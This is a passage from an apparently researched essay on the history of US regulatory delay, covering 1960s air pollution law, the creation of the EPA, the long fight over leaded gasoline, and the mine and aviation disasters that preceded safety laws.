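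HEW issued its first limits in March 1966, for 1968 models. The limits for larger engines were 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) in the exhaust and 1.5% carbon monoxide. A carmaker could be fined $1,000 for each noncompliant car. But HEW tested a prototype, and the law presumed that production cars built to substantially the same design also complied. The 22-year regulatory lag for air pollution is measured to the creation of the EPA, but for new cars alone it would end five years earlier.

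For factories, the 1967 act gave the states the first chance to set standards. HEW divided the country into regions that shared the same air and published what scientists knew about each pollutant. The states were then to choose a standard and write a plan for meeting it. President Johnson had wanted national emission limits for major industries, but Congress ordered a study instead. Congress also gave HEW one strong power after stagnant air trapped pollution over New York City at Thanksgiving in 1966. The department could ask a court to close plants at once if the danger was imminent and local officials had not acted.

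Daniels and colleagues, writing in the *Hastings Law Journal*, find no pollution control before 1970 that was meaningful by modern standards. Ahlers disagrees and traces most of the modern Clean Air Act's mechanisms, including state plans and the certification of new cars, to earlier laws. He is persuasive about where the drafters of the 1970 law got these provisions. But for people living near a smelter, the view of Daniels and colleagues is closer to the truth, since no federal limit applied to the smelter's emissions in ordinary times.

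### Why the public began to care

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) described how pesticides spread through soil, water and food and killed birds and fish far from the fields where farmers had sprayed them. The older conservation movement had drawn heavily on hunters, fishermen and lovers of wilderness, while Carson's readers worried about poisons in their own food. The book helped people see pesticides, smog and sewage as parts of one problem. *The Birth of EPA* (Lewis, 1985) calls the agency "the extended shadow of Rachel Carson," which is generous, since Congress had been passing air and water laws for years before *Silent Spring* appeared.

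Two events in 1969 reinforced this. In January a well blew out beneath a Union Oil platform off Santa Barbara, California, spilling an estimated three million gallons of crude oil into the sea. Television viewers across the country saw volunteers trying to clean oil from dying birds. On June 22 an oil slick caught fire on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland and burned for about half an hour.

The 1969 Cuyahoga fire became famous because it reached an audience that was already worried about pollution. The river had burned a dozen times before, with little attention outside Ohio. A fire in 1912 killed five people, and one in 1952 did more than $1 million in damage, compared with about $50,000 in 1969. Clevelanders had long treated the river as an industrial channel, and a fire on it as a hazard to docks and bridges. That view had begun to change by 1968, when they voted for a $100 million bond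 issue to clean up their water. In August 1969, a few months after the Santa Barbara oil spill, *Time* magazine included the river in a national story about pollution. The fire had been too short for anyone to get a good picture, so the magazine used one from 1952.

Polls showed the same change. In 1965, 17% of Americans told Gallup that reducing air and water pollution should be one of the government's top three domestic priorities, and by 1970 the figure was 53%. Occupational safety never attracted that kind of interest in the 1960s. Elkins, who worked in the budget bureau at the time, still finds the speed at which interest in the environment grew "somewhat of a mystery." He remembers his field being close to a backwater one day, and then everybody was talking about the environment.

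Senator Gaylord Nelson, a Wisconsin Democrat, and Representative Paul McCloskey, a California Republican, sponsored the first Earth Day on April 22, 1970. About 20 million people, a tenth of the population, took part. Demonstrators in New York dragged a net of dead fish down Fifth Avenue. Congress suspended business so that members could appear before their constituents.

### Nixon builds an agency

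Nixon had made the environment an issue in his 1968 campaign, but his record in office was mixed. He set up an advisory council on pollution made up entirely of corporate executives, and critics dismissed his cabinet-level environmental council as ceremonial. Congress acted first, passing the National Environmental Policy Act at the end of 1969. The act required federal agencies to publish the likely environmental effects of their major projects and created a Council on Environmental Quality to advise the president, but it did not regulate private polluters. Nixon signed the act on New Year's Day 1970 and declared that the country had to clean up its air and water "now or never."

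In February 1970, President Nixon sent Congress a 37-point program. It included national air quality standards, tougher limits for cars, tests on cars from the production line, a tax on lead in gasoline, and $10 billion for sewage treatment over five years, of which the federal government would pay $4 billion.

Roy Ash, the founder of the conglomerate Litton Industries and head of a presidential council on reorganizing the government, had been asked who should run pollution control. EPA's history *The Guardian* recounts that Ash at first wanted one department for both pollution and natural resources. By April he had changed his mind and recommended a separate agency for pollution alone. His council was concerned about divided loyalties. The Agriculture Department, for example, decided which pesticides could be sold while also promoting farming. Nixon generally opposed new independent agencies,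 and he told Congress that he was making an exception for this one.

Ash's staff then had to decide what counted as environmental protection. Elkins, who worked on the plan, recalls that they considered moving HEW's occupational health program into the new agency because it studied many of the same chemicals, but concluded that workplaces were too different a setting. They also left out rat control in cities and radiation from microwave ovens. The water program received $1.2 billion of the new agency's $1.4 billion budget.

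Congress could reject Reorganization Plan No. 3 but could not amend it, so nobody could bargain over its parts or exempt a favorite program. Representative John Dingell of Michigan proposed a larger cabinet department that would also include programs from Defense, Transportation and Housing, but the committees backed Nixon's version. Five days after the EPA opened in December, Ruckelshaus announced that the agency had "no obligation to promote commerce or agriculture." But it still had only the old laws to enforce, and its lawyers had to rely on an 1899 law against some factories that discharged hot water into lakes and streams.

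### Nixon against Muskie

The Clean Air Act of 1970 came out of a separate political contest. Muskie was the Senate's leading authority on pollution and Nixon's likely opponent in 1972. With his February program, Nixon threatened to take the issue from him. In May a group working for Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, published a report that personally criticized Muskie for the weakness of the 1967 act.

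Muskie responded with a bill that required roughly the same strict limits on car emissions that the administration had proposed, but by 1975 instead of 1980. The encyclopedia entry *National Emissions Standards Act (1965)* quotes him telling the Senate that if Americans could not live without the car, Detroit could make one "with which Americans can live." Manufacturers said they did not know how to meet the deadline. They lobbied hard against the bill and won a few concessions in committee. Material in the Congressional Record describes a provision from John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, that would let carmakers argue in court that the 1975 limits were impossible to meet, and another provision that would let them share pollution-control technology without breaking antitrust law.

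The Senate passed the bill 73 to 0 in September, and Nixon signed the final version on December 31 without inviting Muskie to the ceremony. It required the EPA to set national air quality standards that protected health with a margin of safety. States had to write plans to meet those standards, and new industrial plants had to meet national emission limits. Cars had to emit 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxide by 1976. Congress set these cuts itself and left engineers to work out how to achieve them, whereas in 1965 it had told HEW to consider cost and feasibility before choosing a limit for cars.

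### Did industry want federal law?

Public opinion explains what happened in 1970 better than it explains the acts of 1965 and 1967, which came before the environmental movement had much of a lobby in Washington. Those earlier acts are puzzling because clean air benefits millions of people a little each, which makes them hard to organize, while the cost falls on a few companies with strong reason to fight. *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, 1985) argues that some of those companies came to want a federal law. Environmentalists had begun to win in particular states and cities. Carmakers faced the prospect of building different cars for different states, and coal producers could lose customers wherever a city restricted sulfur in fuel. A single federal law, preferably a mild one, could replace the stricter and conflicting local ones.

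The 1965 act fits this only in part. After years of asking for more research, carmakers told a House subcommittee that they could put California's type of equipment on every new car by the 1968 model year if federal law required it. HEW had also warned of the "chaotic effect" of conflicting state rules. But the act contained no clause displacing state law, and not every manufacturer wanted federal rules. The University of Delaware's account of the bill mentions a letter in which Caterpillar, the leading maker of diesel equipment, said it preferred state regulation to national. Caterpillar may have had less to fear from the states because California's rules were aimed at cars.

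The carmakers made their offer after years of delay. Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wrote in a letter printed in the Senate hearings *Air Pollution-1967* (1967) that voluntary cooperation with the industry had failed. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the carmakers for conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution controls, according to The Pop History Dig. The companies settled that year without admitting to the conspiracy. This record makes it unlikely that they had come to favor regulation for its own sake, and it supports the view that California had forced them to make the offer.

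The 1967 act is much better evidence. It barred states from setting emission limits for new cars unless they had adopted their own before March 30, 1966, the day HEW issued the federal limits. Only California qualified. HEW had to let California keep stricter limits unless it found that the state did not need them or that they conflicted with the federal act's requirements on feasibility. Dingell, whose Michigan district depended on the car industry, tried to leave the exemption to HEW's discretion. California's members of both parties fought him on the House floor and won. Carmakers got a uniform rule in 49 states but still had to meet a separate one in California, the country's largest car market.

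Coal's allies used the federal law to slow regulation down rather than to displace state law. HEW had published a report on the health effects of sulfur oxides in March 1967, and the industry attacked it because cities could use it to justify limits on high-sulfur coal. Two West Virginians, Senator Jennings Randolph and Representative Harley Staggers, chaired the committees that handled the air bill, and Johnson thanked both when he signed it, as the Byrd Center's *West Virginians Lead the Fight to Prevent Air Pollution* notes. The act made HEW reconsider its existing findings after consulting more widely, and it replaced national limits for industry with a study. But it left states free to set stricter air quality standards than the federal government approved.

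The theory does not fit 1963, when industry wanted local control and the strictest cities and states wanted a federal act, perhaps because few companies yet faced serious rules anywhere. It does not fit 1970 either, and Elliott and colleagues did not claim that it did. They attributed that year's law to the rivalry between Nixon and Muskie. Neither man could risk looking weaker on pollution, so each kept proposing stricter measures, and the final law was stricter than either had first proposed.

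*A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston, 2014) argues instead that the older industrial states wanted to handicap their competitors. They were already cleaning up because their richer residents demanded it, and a national minimum would stop cleaner, less developed states from luring factories away with laxer rules. That would explain why places with strong controls asked for federal help in 1963. But the paper goes too far in also denying that federal law came about because pollution crossed state lines or because states feared losing industry. Delaware had asked for federal help because Maryland's pollution was blowing across the border, and Ruckelshaus had worked under a governor of Indiana who worried about driving companies out.

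## What delayed regulation after harm was known?

Officials had good records of factory injuries and coal smoke long before any federal agency could act on them, and the delay had several causes. The main obstacles to regulating sudden accidents were legal and political. Evidence was usually harder to get for diseases that take years to appear, especially when the companies selling the product paid for most of the research. The effort to regulate leaded gasoline, which went on sale in 1923 and remained legal until the end of 1995, met nearly all of these obstacles.

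### Limits on federal power

Until the late 1930s, the Supreme Court mostly treated manufacturing and mining as local activities, which Congress could not regulate through its power over interstate commerce. States could regulate them but feared losing factories to laxer neighbors.

Child labor shows how these two problems combined. In 1916 Congress banned interstate trade in products from factories that employed young children, partly because states with strict laws were competing against states without them. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), saying Congress had no power to even out such competition. So the federal government could not act for the states, which hesitated to act alone. Congress passed another child labor law in 1938, which the Court upheld in 1941 after changing its view of interstate commerce.

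Small states had another reason to delay regulation. Mulligan and Shleifer point out in *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation* (2005) that a regulatory agency has fixed costs, so a state with few affected people gets less benefit for the money it spends.

The constitutional limit helps explain why some regulatory lags were much longer than others. Federal enforcement reached steamboats after 28 years and aircraft after 18, both of which cross state lines, but it took a century to reach factories and coal mines, which don't. The limit does not fully explain the lags, however. It had gone by 1941, 29 years before OSHA was created, and drugs had a lag of 90 years even though they also cross state lines.

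### Concentrated costs and scattered benefits

Suppose a rule would cost three companies $10 million each and save 100 million people 50 cents each. The rule is worth having, because it would save $50 million and cost $30 million. But each company would gladly spend $1 million on lobbyists to stop it, while hardly anyone would write a letter to save 50 cents. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Members of a large group benefit whether or not they help, and one person's help makes almost no difference, so most people leave the work to others.

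In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that such rules pass only when somebody acts on behalf of the unorganized public, usually a politician or campaigner who can use a scandal to put opponents on the defensive. Ralph Nader and Edmund Muskie did this for clean air. In *Discovering Patterns in Regulatory History*, Eisner (1994) ties the health and environmental laws of the 1960s and 1970s to a slower change, as postwar growth left more people free to care about the quality of life.

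This theory fits pollution better than factory work. Injured workers were easier to identify than people who breathed smoke, and many had unions, yet they waited longer for a federal law. The theory is also hard to test, since one can nearly always find a skilled campaigner after a law has passed. It better predicts who will turn up to a hearing. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), who had drafted the EPA's rule on leaded gasoline, recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* that the oil and lead industries gave most of the testimony at the agency's 1972 hearings on it.

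### Why courts were not enough

Americans in the 19th century relied heavily on liability to make businesses careful. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) argues that liability worked while firms were small and stopped working when they grew.

In their model, a firm will pay for a safety precaution only if it costs less than the penalty the firm expects for skipping it. A court acts only after an accident, and accidents are rare, so its penalty has to be large to deter the firm. An inspector can notice a missing machine guard on any visit, so a small fine is enough. But a firm can also spend money on escaping the penalty, through delay, better lawyers, political pressure or bribes, and it will do so if that costs less than paying the penalty.

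Suppose, as an invented example, that a precaution costs a small firm $10,000 and cuts the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. Under strict liability, the firm pays for every accident, so the precaution saves it money only if the penalty exceeds $10,000 divided by 0.02, or $500,000. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it skipped the precaution, so the penalty must exceed $10,000 divided by 0.03, or about $333,000. If an inspector catches half of all violations, a fine of just over $20,000 is enough. The table assumes that any firm can escape a penalty by spending $1 million, and that the cost of the precaution grows with the size of the firm.

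| Size of firm | Strict liability | Negligence | Inspection | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $500,000 | $333,000 | $20,000 | All three |
| 10 times larger | $5 million | $3.3 million | $200,000 | Inspection |
| 100 times larger | $50 million | $33 million | $2 million | Nothing |

Firms grew enormously. An incomplete federal survey in 1832 found 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000, while 278 firms had assets above $20 million in 1917.

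The model gives a good reason for replacing courts with inspectors, but it dates the change to 1887–1917, half a century before OSHA. It also assumes that courts can identify who caused the harm. If only one victim in ten can prove the cause, the penalty must be ten times larger to deter equally, while the fine for breaking a written rule stays the same. Liability can therefore fail for slow diseases even if every judge is honest.

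### Slow disease and the control of evidence

The harm from a slow poison is harder to trace than the harm from a boiler explosion, which has an obvious time, place and cause. The illness may have several other possible causes, and the person may have changed jobs or moved away since being exposed. Researchers have to compare many exposed people with similar people who were not exposed, which takes years. If everyone has been exposed, they have no comparison group.

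A company that makes a toxic product often has the money to study its effects, and it knows which workers handled the product. A government without its own research budget may have to rely on the company's results. The company can obscure the harm without lying, by choosing short studies, looking only for severe symptoms or declining to publish.

### Leaded gasoline goes on sale

Engines in the early 1920s knocked when designers raised the compression to get more power from the fuel. In 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped the knock. The first leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923 and needed no premarket approval.

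In October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark had already written to warn the Public Health Service that the additive had caused several serious cases of lead poisoning during production, and that lead dust would probably hang near the ground on busy streets. An official there proposed experiments. The director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on industry's data instead. When the Surgeon General asked the DuPont company about the danger, Midgley replied that nobody had any experimental data but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. Rosner and Markowitz found these letters in the National Archives (*A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985).

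At this point, harm to the public was a plausible prediction. The government had the burden of proving it but had not set aside money to do so.

General Motors then agreed to pay for a study by the federal Bureau of Mines, on condition that the bureau released no progress reports. The bureau avoided the word "lead" in its internal letters in case they leaked. By June 1924 General Motors had the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. That August the new Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, formed to sell the additive, asked for the right to approve manuscripts, and the bureau agreed.

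In late October 1924, tetraethyl lead poisoned most of the workers at a Standard Oil plant at Bayway, New Jersey. Five of the 49 men died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. A supervisor suggested that the men had gone insane from working too hard. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings that exhaust from leaded gasoline posed little danger to the public.

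New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded gasoline, and New York City's ban lasted more than three years. Fear of losing industry was a weak obstacle, because banning the sale of a fuel does not drive away factories. But the bans rested on evidence about men who had handled the concentrated liquid, and almost nobody had studied people who breathed the exhaust for years.

### The conference of 1925

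Surgeon General Hugh Cumming called a one-day conference on leaded gasoline in Washington for May 20, 1925. The makers had stopped selling the fuel two weeks earlier. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Cumming opened by explaining that no federal law let his service control interstate shipments of such a substance, even if it proved harmful.

This was mainly a gap in the statutes. Congress had regulated food and drugs in interstate commerce since 1906, and even under *Hammer* it could keep harmful products out of that commerce. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, asked the conference for a law to prevent the situation from recurring, but Congress gave no agency power over lead in gasoline until 1970.

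Henderson estimated from measurements of carbon monoxide that a person on a busy street would inhale half a milligram of lead in ten hours. One authority expected a milligram a day to cause distinct poisoning. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that adding lead to all the country's gasoline would scatter 50,000 tons of it a year, and he wanted proof that this was safe before sales resumed. Frank Howard of the Ethyl company called the additive an "apparent gift of God." Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised the industry, put the burden of proof on critics. He promised the company would stop selling the fuel if anyone showed "an actual hazard," but said it should not give up such a valuable product because of opinions.

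Two health officials proposed keeping sales suspended until an expert committee reported. A Pennsylvania official objected that the committee would then have no exposed people to study. Howard was inclined to agree that sales should stop for now, but objected "most strenuously" to the conference asking for it. In the end, the delegates praised the company's own decision to suspend sales and resolved that only public money should pay for the investigation.

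Most public health delegates did not want to ban the fuel without clearer proof. Even so, industry clearly had more resources than the government. Several of the country's largest companies had sent executives and consultants, while Cumming apologized that the government could not pay the professors' train fares.

The committee took seven months and studied 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, including 77 drivers who had used leaded gasoline for about two years and 36 who had not. In January 1926 it found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that regulations controlled its sale and use. But it had detected some lead stored in the body. It warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and asked Congress to pay for further research. One member, the Yale public health professor C.-E. A. Winslow, wanted the report to say plainly that the committee had not had time for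 a more extensive study.

The study was reasonable evidence that drivers were not suffering rapid, severe poisoning, but it could provide almost no evidence about children or about anyone's health after twenty years.

### Forty years of industry research

The Public Health Service did not continue the work. It accepted Kehoe's argument that the industry should pay for it, since the committee had found no immediate danger. Ethyl voluntarily adopted the committee's safety measures for workers, but the wider public got no equivalent protection. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, describes this as a precedent for self-regulation, in which the industry promised to act if harm was proved while controlling most of the research that might have proved it.

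Kehoe became medical director of Ethyl and head of the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The lead industry built the laboratory, financed most of his research and paid his salary, apart from $1 a year from the university. He later wrote that the laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead.

Kehoe's main finding was that people who had never worked with tetraethyl lead also had lead in their bodies. He concluded that a certain amount was normal, and that poisoning began only above a threshold that ordinary people did not reach. But his comparison groups had also been exposed to lead, as Needleman (1998) explains in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*. The first group worked in the same plant as the exposed men. When critics objected, Kehoe tested villagers in rural Mexico, but they ate from lead-glazed dishes. He was right that lead was everywhere,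 but that did not show it was harmless.

From 1926 to the mid-1960s, the main causes of delay were therefore the slow onset of disease and control of the evidence, and each made the other worse. Doctors looked for the dramatic symptoms they knew from factories and seldom found them among the general public. Independent scientists might have looked for subtler harm, but they had little money to do so. The constitutional obstacle disappeared during these years, but this made no difference to leaded gasoline.

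### Patterson and the phase-out

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring the age of the earth, but lead from the air, water and chemicals in his laboratory kept contaminating his samples. He built an extremely clean room, which let him measure much smaller amounts of lead than Kehoe could. He eventually compared the lead in modern people with that in ancient mummies, and used cores of Greenland ice to trace how lead in the air had changed over time.

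In 1965 Patterson wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult." According to Caltech, he estimated that people carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended publishing it so that Patterson would display his own faults. Patterson later said that men from Ethyl had visited him and tried to buy him out with research money. Needleman reports that Patterson then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. The timing is suspicious but does not prove why either contract ended.

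Muskie questioned both men at Senate hearings in 1966. Kehoe said there was no present hazard, and that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive." Patterson replied a week later that the lead levels typical of a polluted country were not natural. Patterson had strong evidence that industry had greatly increased people's exposure to lead, but much less evidence about its effects on their health.

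Congress provided the missing legal power in the Clean Air Act of 1970. Harley Staggers told a colleague in the House that the bill would let the government order lead out of gasoline for the first time, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (2011). Carmakers planned to meet the act's exhaust limits with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so new cars would need unleaded fuel whether or not lead was poisonous. This split the old alliance between the car and lead industries.

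The EPA still had to justify removing lead from the fuel of older cars. Its first proposal, in February 1972, relied on an equation linking lead in the air to lead in blood, but critics showed that the equation ignored other sources of lead. A revised proposal in January 1973 emphasized the dust and dirt that children swallowed near busy roads. The EPA did not rely on Patterson's work, partly because his work did not link specific amounts of lead in gasoline to specific levels in people, and partly because the industry had spent years attacking it.

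Opposition came from inside the government too. The health department said it had no firm evidence that lead from gasoline harmed the general public, and some specialists feared that the campaign would draw money away from removing lead paint. An oil shortage in late 1973 made any new burden on refineries unpopular. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, and that October a court gave the EPA 30 days to decide. In November, the EPA announced a limit of 1.7 grams of lead per gallon by July 1975, falling to 0.6 by July 1978.

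Ethyl and other companies sued, and three appeals judges set the rule aside in January 1975. The full D.C. Circuit reversed them in March 1976, holding in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* that the EPA could regulate a fuel that "will endanger" health once the agency found a significant risk, without first proving that the fuel had injured anyone. The ruling rejected the standard of proof that Kehoe had proposed in 1925.

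The rest of the phase-out took another two decades. In 1985 the EPA ordered that the limit for refiners fall from 1.10 grams of lead per gallon to 0.10 by the following January. The full ban took effect on January 1, 1996 (Federal Register, 1996).

By then scientists knew far more about small doses of lead. Bridbord and Hanson point out that in the early 1970s virtually every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, so researchers had no group with low exposure for comparison. They could identify harm below that level only after the phase-out had begun, so the EPA might never have got this evidence if it had waited for it before acting.

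The regulatory lag was 46 years if counted from the Bayway deaths, or five if counted from Patterson's 1965 paper. The longer figure is the right one for the workers, whose poisoning was clear in 1924. For the public, most of the delay came from lacking the right evidence, although the people who asked for it in 1925 described fairly well what to look for.

### Was the doubt real?

Officials may have waited because they were honestly unsure whether exhaust from leaded gasoline harmed the public, and because the fuel was useful. In 1925, critics could not cite a confirmed case of someone being poisoned by exhaust in the street. As late as the 1960s, doctors mainly associated childhood lead poisoning with old paint. The lead additive also allowed better engines at a time when many people expected oil to run short.

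The benefits are a weaker argument for using lead in particular. Charles Kettering, Ethyl's president, told the 1925 conference that fuels containing alcohol or aromatic compounds could also be used at high compression without knocking, but that ordinary gasoline could not. The historian William Kovarik, in *Ethyl lead gas history*, accuses executives of falsely claiming they had no alternative. Some alternatives would have cost more or needed different refineries, but without premarket approval, Ethyl never had to show that lead was worth the added risk.

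Other historians argue that industries manufactured the doubt. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how a small group of scientists helped prolong controversies over tobacco, acid rain and climate change after the evidence had become strong. David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran OSHA, makes a similar case about workplace chemicals in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008). Markowitz and Rosner's *Deceit and Denial* (2002) covers lead and the plastics industry.

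The archives support much of this for leaded gasoline. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, advised Ethyl while passing its critics' arguments to the government. He also wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* defending the fuel's safety. Frederick Flinn, who studied the fuel for Ethyl, privately told a federal official that he was convinced there was some hazard. But these records do not show that the companies had proof in the 1920s that exhaust was poisoning the public. Tobacco companies later disputed strong evidence, some of it their own, whereas Ethyl and its partners in 1925 kept control of the studies while the effect on the public was still unknown.

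The doubt was therefore real at first, but the arrangement of 1926 kept it going much longer than necessary. Gregory Howard notes in his review of *The Polluters* (2011), a history of chemical pollution, that many of the scientists who helped polluters were well-meaning and thought they knew best how to manage the problem. Kehoe may have been one of them. His confidence would have done less harm if other laboratories had been able to check his work.

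### An older tradition of regulation

Two legal historians question whether government was as inactive as this account suggests. William Novak's *The People's Welfare* (1996) describes many local and state rules in 19th-century America on gunpowder, wooden buildings, food markets and disease. Jerry Mashaw's *Creating the Administrative Constitution* (2012) finds that federal agencies, including the steamboat inspectors of 1852, made and enforced rules from the republic's first decades onward.

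This seriously weakens Glaeser and Shleifer's statement that regulation was rare before the Progressive Era, and it makes it hard to blame the delay on a general American dislike of regulation. But many of Novak's examples are local rules against dangers that people could see or smell. A town didn't need laboratory tests to decide to move a gunpowder store away from houses, but it could do little about a poison that spread slowly from every car in the country.

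### Why accidents and slow diseases differed

Lack of evidence seldom explains much of the delay in regulation after sudden accidents. Nobody doubted that fire had killed the miners at Avondale in 1869. Until about 1940, limits on federal power and the states' fear of losing industry explain much of the delay. After that, the better explanation is organized opposition from employers, helped by the belief that courts and workers' compensation were already dealing with the problem.

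For slow diseases, the evidence and who pays for it matter most. The disease of match workers was an exception. It developed slowly, but it rotted the jaw in a way that doctors could recognize, and it was concentrated in one trade. A safer chemical was also available, and the Diamond Match Company gave up its patent on it in 1911, the year before Congress taxed the poisonous matches. Lead from exhaust had no such distinctive sign at low doses, and everyone was exposed to it.

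Good evidence did not always bring quick action either, as the case of the uranium miners shows. The miners' radiation limit and the law on leaded gasoline both came between 1967 and 1970, when Congress and the White House were unusually willing to regulate. If Patterson had published in 1935, he might have waited much longer than five years for a law.

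## Does it take a disaster to get a safety law?

A disaster seems to improve a safety law's chances of passing, but legislators sometimes pass strong safety laws without one, and disasters don't usually lead to strong laws. Disasters are still the usual explanation for why Congress becomes willing to regulate when it does. Pilots say that their rules are "written in blood," and AVweb's *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958* agrees that deaths usually come first.

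In the table, a disaster is an accident or a single project that killed many civilians. A strong law is one that lets a public body enforce safety rules on the people doing the dangerous work.

| | Strong law | No strong law |
|---|---|---|
| **Disaster** | Farmington mine explosion, 1968, and the coal act of 1969; Grand Canyon air collision, 1956, and the aviation act of 1958 | Monongah mine explosion, 1907; Hawk's Nest tunnel, 1930–31 |
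| **No civilian disaster** | Britain's Red Flag Act, 1865; Air Commerce Act, 1926; atomic energy acts, 1946 and 1954; recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | Uranium mining, 1947–67; coal dust before 1969 |

The DNA guidelines are a borderline case because they were binding only on laboratories that received federal money. Most dangerous activities at most times belong in the bottom right cell, because they kill people one at a time and don't lead to a law.

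### Five mine disasters and five laws

Coal mining allows the best comparison because Congress responded to disasters in the industry at least five times. The descriptions of the laws are based on *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health* by the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which regulates mines today.

| Disaster | Deaths | Law that followed | What the law lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
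| 1907, Monongah, West Virginia | 362 | 1910, Bureau of Mines | Any power to inspect |
| 1940, Bartley, West Virginia | 91 | 1941, right of entry for federal inspectors | Safety rules |
| 1947, Centralia, Illinois | 111 | 1947, safety standards that expired after a year | Enforcement |
| 1951, West Frankfort, Illinois | 119 | 1952, Federal Coal Mine Safety Act | Fines for breaking the standards; coverage of small and surface mines |
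| 1968, Farmington, West Virginia | 78 | 1969, Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act | None of these |

The deadliest of the five disasters led to the weakest law, and the least deadly led to the strongest.

Newspapers paid little attention to ordinary mining deaths before Monongah. William Graebner's *Coalmining Safety in the Progressive Period* finds no public outcry for safer mines between 1900 and 1907. It describes a telephone call that Crystal Eastman overheard in 1907 during the Pittsburgh Survey. A coroner's deputy told a reporter that falling slate had killed a man at Thom's Run and added, "You don't want that, do you?", and the reporter evidently didn't want the story.

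The death of 362 men at once drew unusual attention. But when the U.S. Congress (1910) created the Bureau of Mines, it told the bureau to investigate accidents and publish recommendations, and expressly denied its staff any authority to inspect or supervise mines in any state. Mine owners in the West had been lobbying for a federal mining bureau since the 1890s, so Congress already had a proposal for a research office. The prevailing view was also that the Constitution left mine inspection to the states.

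Later laws added one power at a time. Coal operators successfully lobbied to weaken each law, according to e-WV, West Virginia's online encyclopedia. President Harry Truman had sent Congress a stronger proposal before the 1952 act, and when he signed the act he complained that it fell far short. The act concentrated on preventing major disasters. In *Letter to the President of the Senate*, Johnson (1968) acknowledged that there had been fewer major disasters in the sixteen years since, but he counted more than 5,500 miners killed on the job in that time.

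President Johnson proposed a new coal mine act in a letter on September 11, 1968. Federal inspectors had too little authority at the working face, where miners cut the coal and nearly half of the fatal accidents happened. They had no authority over coal dust, although at least one in ten active miners had a serious lung disease. More than 80% of underground mines had broken at least one federal safety standard the year before. The bill addressed these problems, added fines and extended the law to surface mines. Congress adjourned that fall without passing it.

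Ten weeks after Johnson's letter, an explosion hit the Consol No. 9 mine at Farmington with 99 miners underground. Twenty-one escaped. MacLaury gives the death toll as 68, but MSHA's *Mine Disaster* puts it at 78, which matches the number who did not get out.

The act that followed in 1969 contained most of what Johnson had asked for. MSHA's *1969 Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act Passed* lists four inspections a year at every underground mine, mandatory fines for all violations and criminal penalties for willful ones. The act also went beyond Johnson's bill by paying benefits to miners disabled by black lung, which coal dust causes. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 389 to 4. According to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, Nixon threatened to veto the act over the benefits, and 1,200 workers went on strike before he signed it.

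The shock of Farmington can't explain all of this, since several deadlier explosions had led to laws that West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *President Nixon Signs Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act* describes as mostly full of loopholes or short of money for enforcement. By early 1969, however, three doctors were touring the West Virginia coalfields to explain black lung, miners had gone on strike over the dust that causes it, and Farmington widows were lobbying. The explosion killed only a quarter of the 311 coal miners who died in accidents in 1968, and dust was disabling many thousands more. Farmington drew national attention to coal mining, and miners used that attention to win protection from dust.

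### The Grand Canyon collision

On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both had left Los Angeles that morning within three minutes of each other. According to the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports from both planes about 18 minutes before the crash. Both crews said they were at 21,000 feet and expected to cross the same line at 10:31. The controller did not warn them. The planes were in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots were supposed to watch out for each other, so the rules did not require a warning.

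The government had known for years that air traffic control was out of date. Milner and Garonzik (1983), in *FAA's Silver Anniversary*, date the plan to modernize it to 1948. The Truman administration adopted the plan the next year, but the Korean War and then budget cuts delayed it. By 1955 the Civil Aeronautics Administration, which ran air traffic control, had the same staffing as in 1947, although airline passenger traffic had doubled since 1949. There were 65 midair collisions in the five years before 1955, but they involved small planes and received little notice.

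A collision over Cincinnati that killed 15 people in January 1955 prompted more action. President Dwight Eisenhower appointed a study group, which reported a year later that the risk of midair collisions had reached critical proportions. He then chose Edward Curtis to write a comprehensive plan, all before the Grand Canyon crash.

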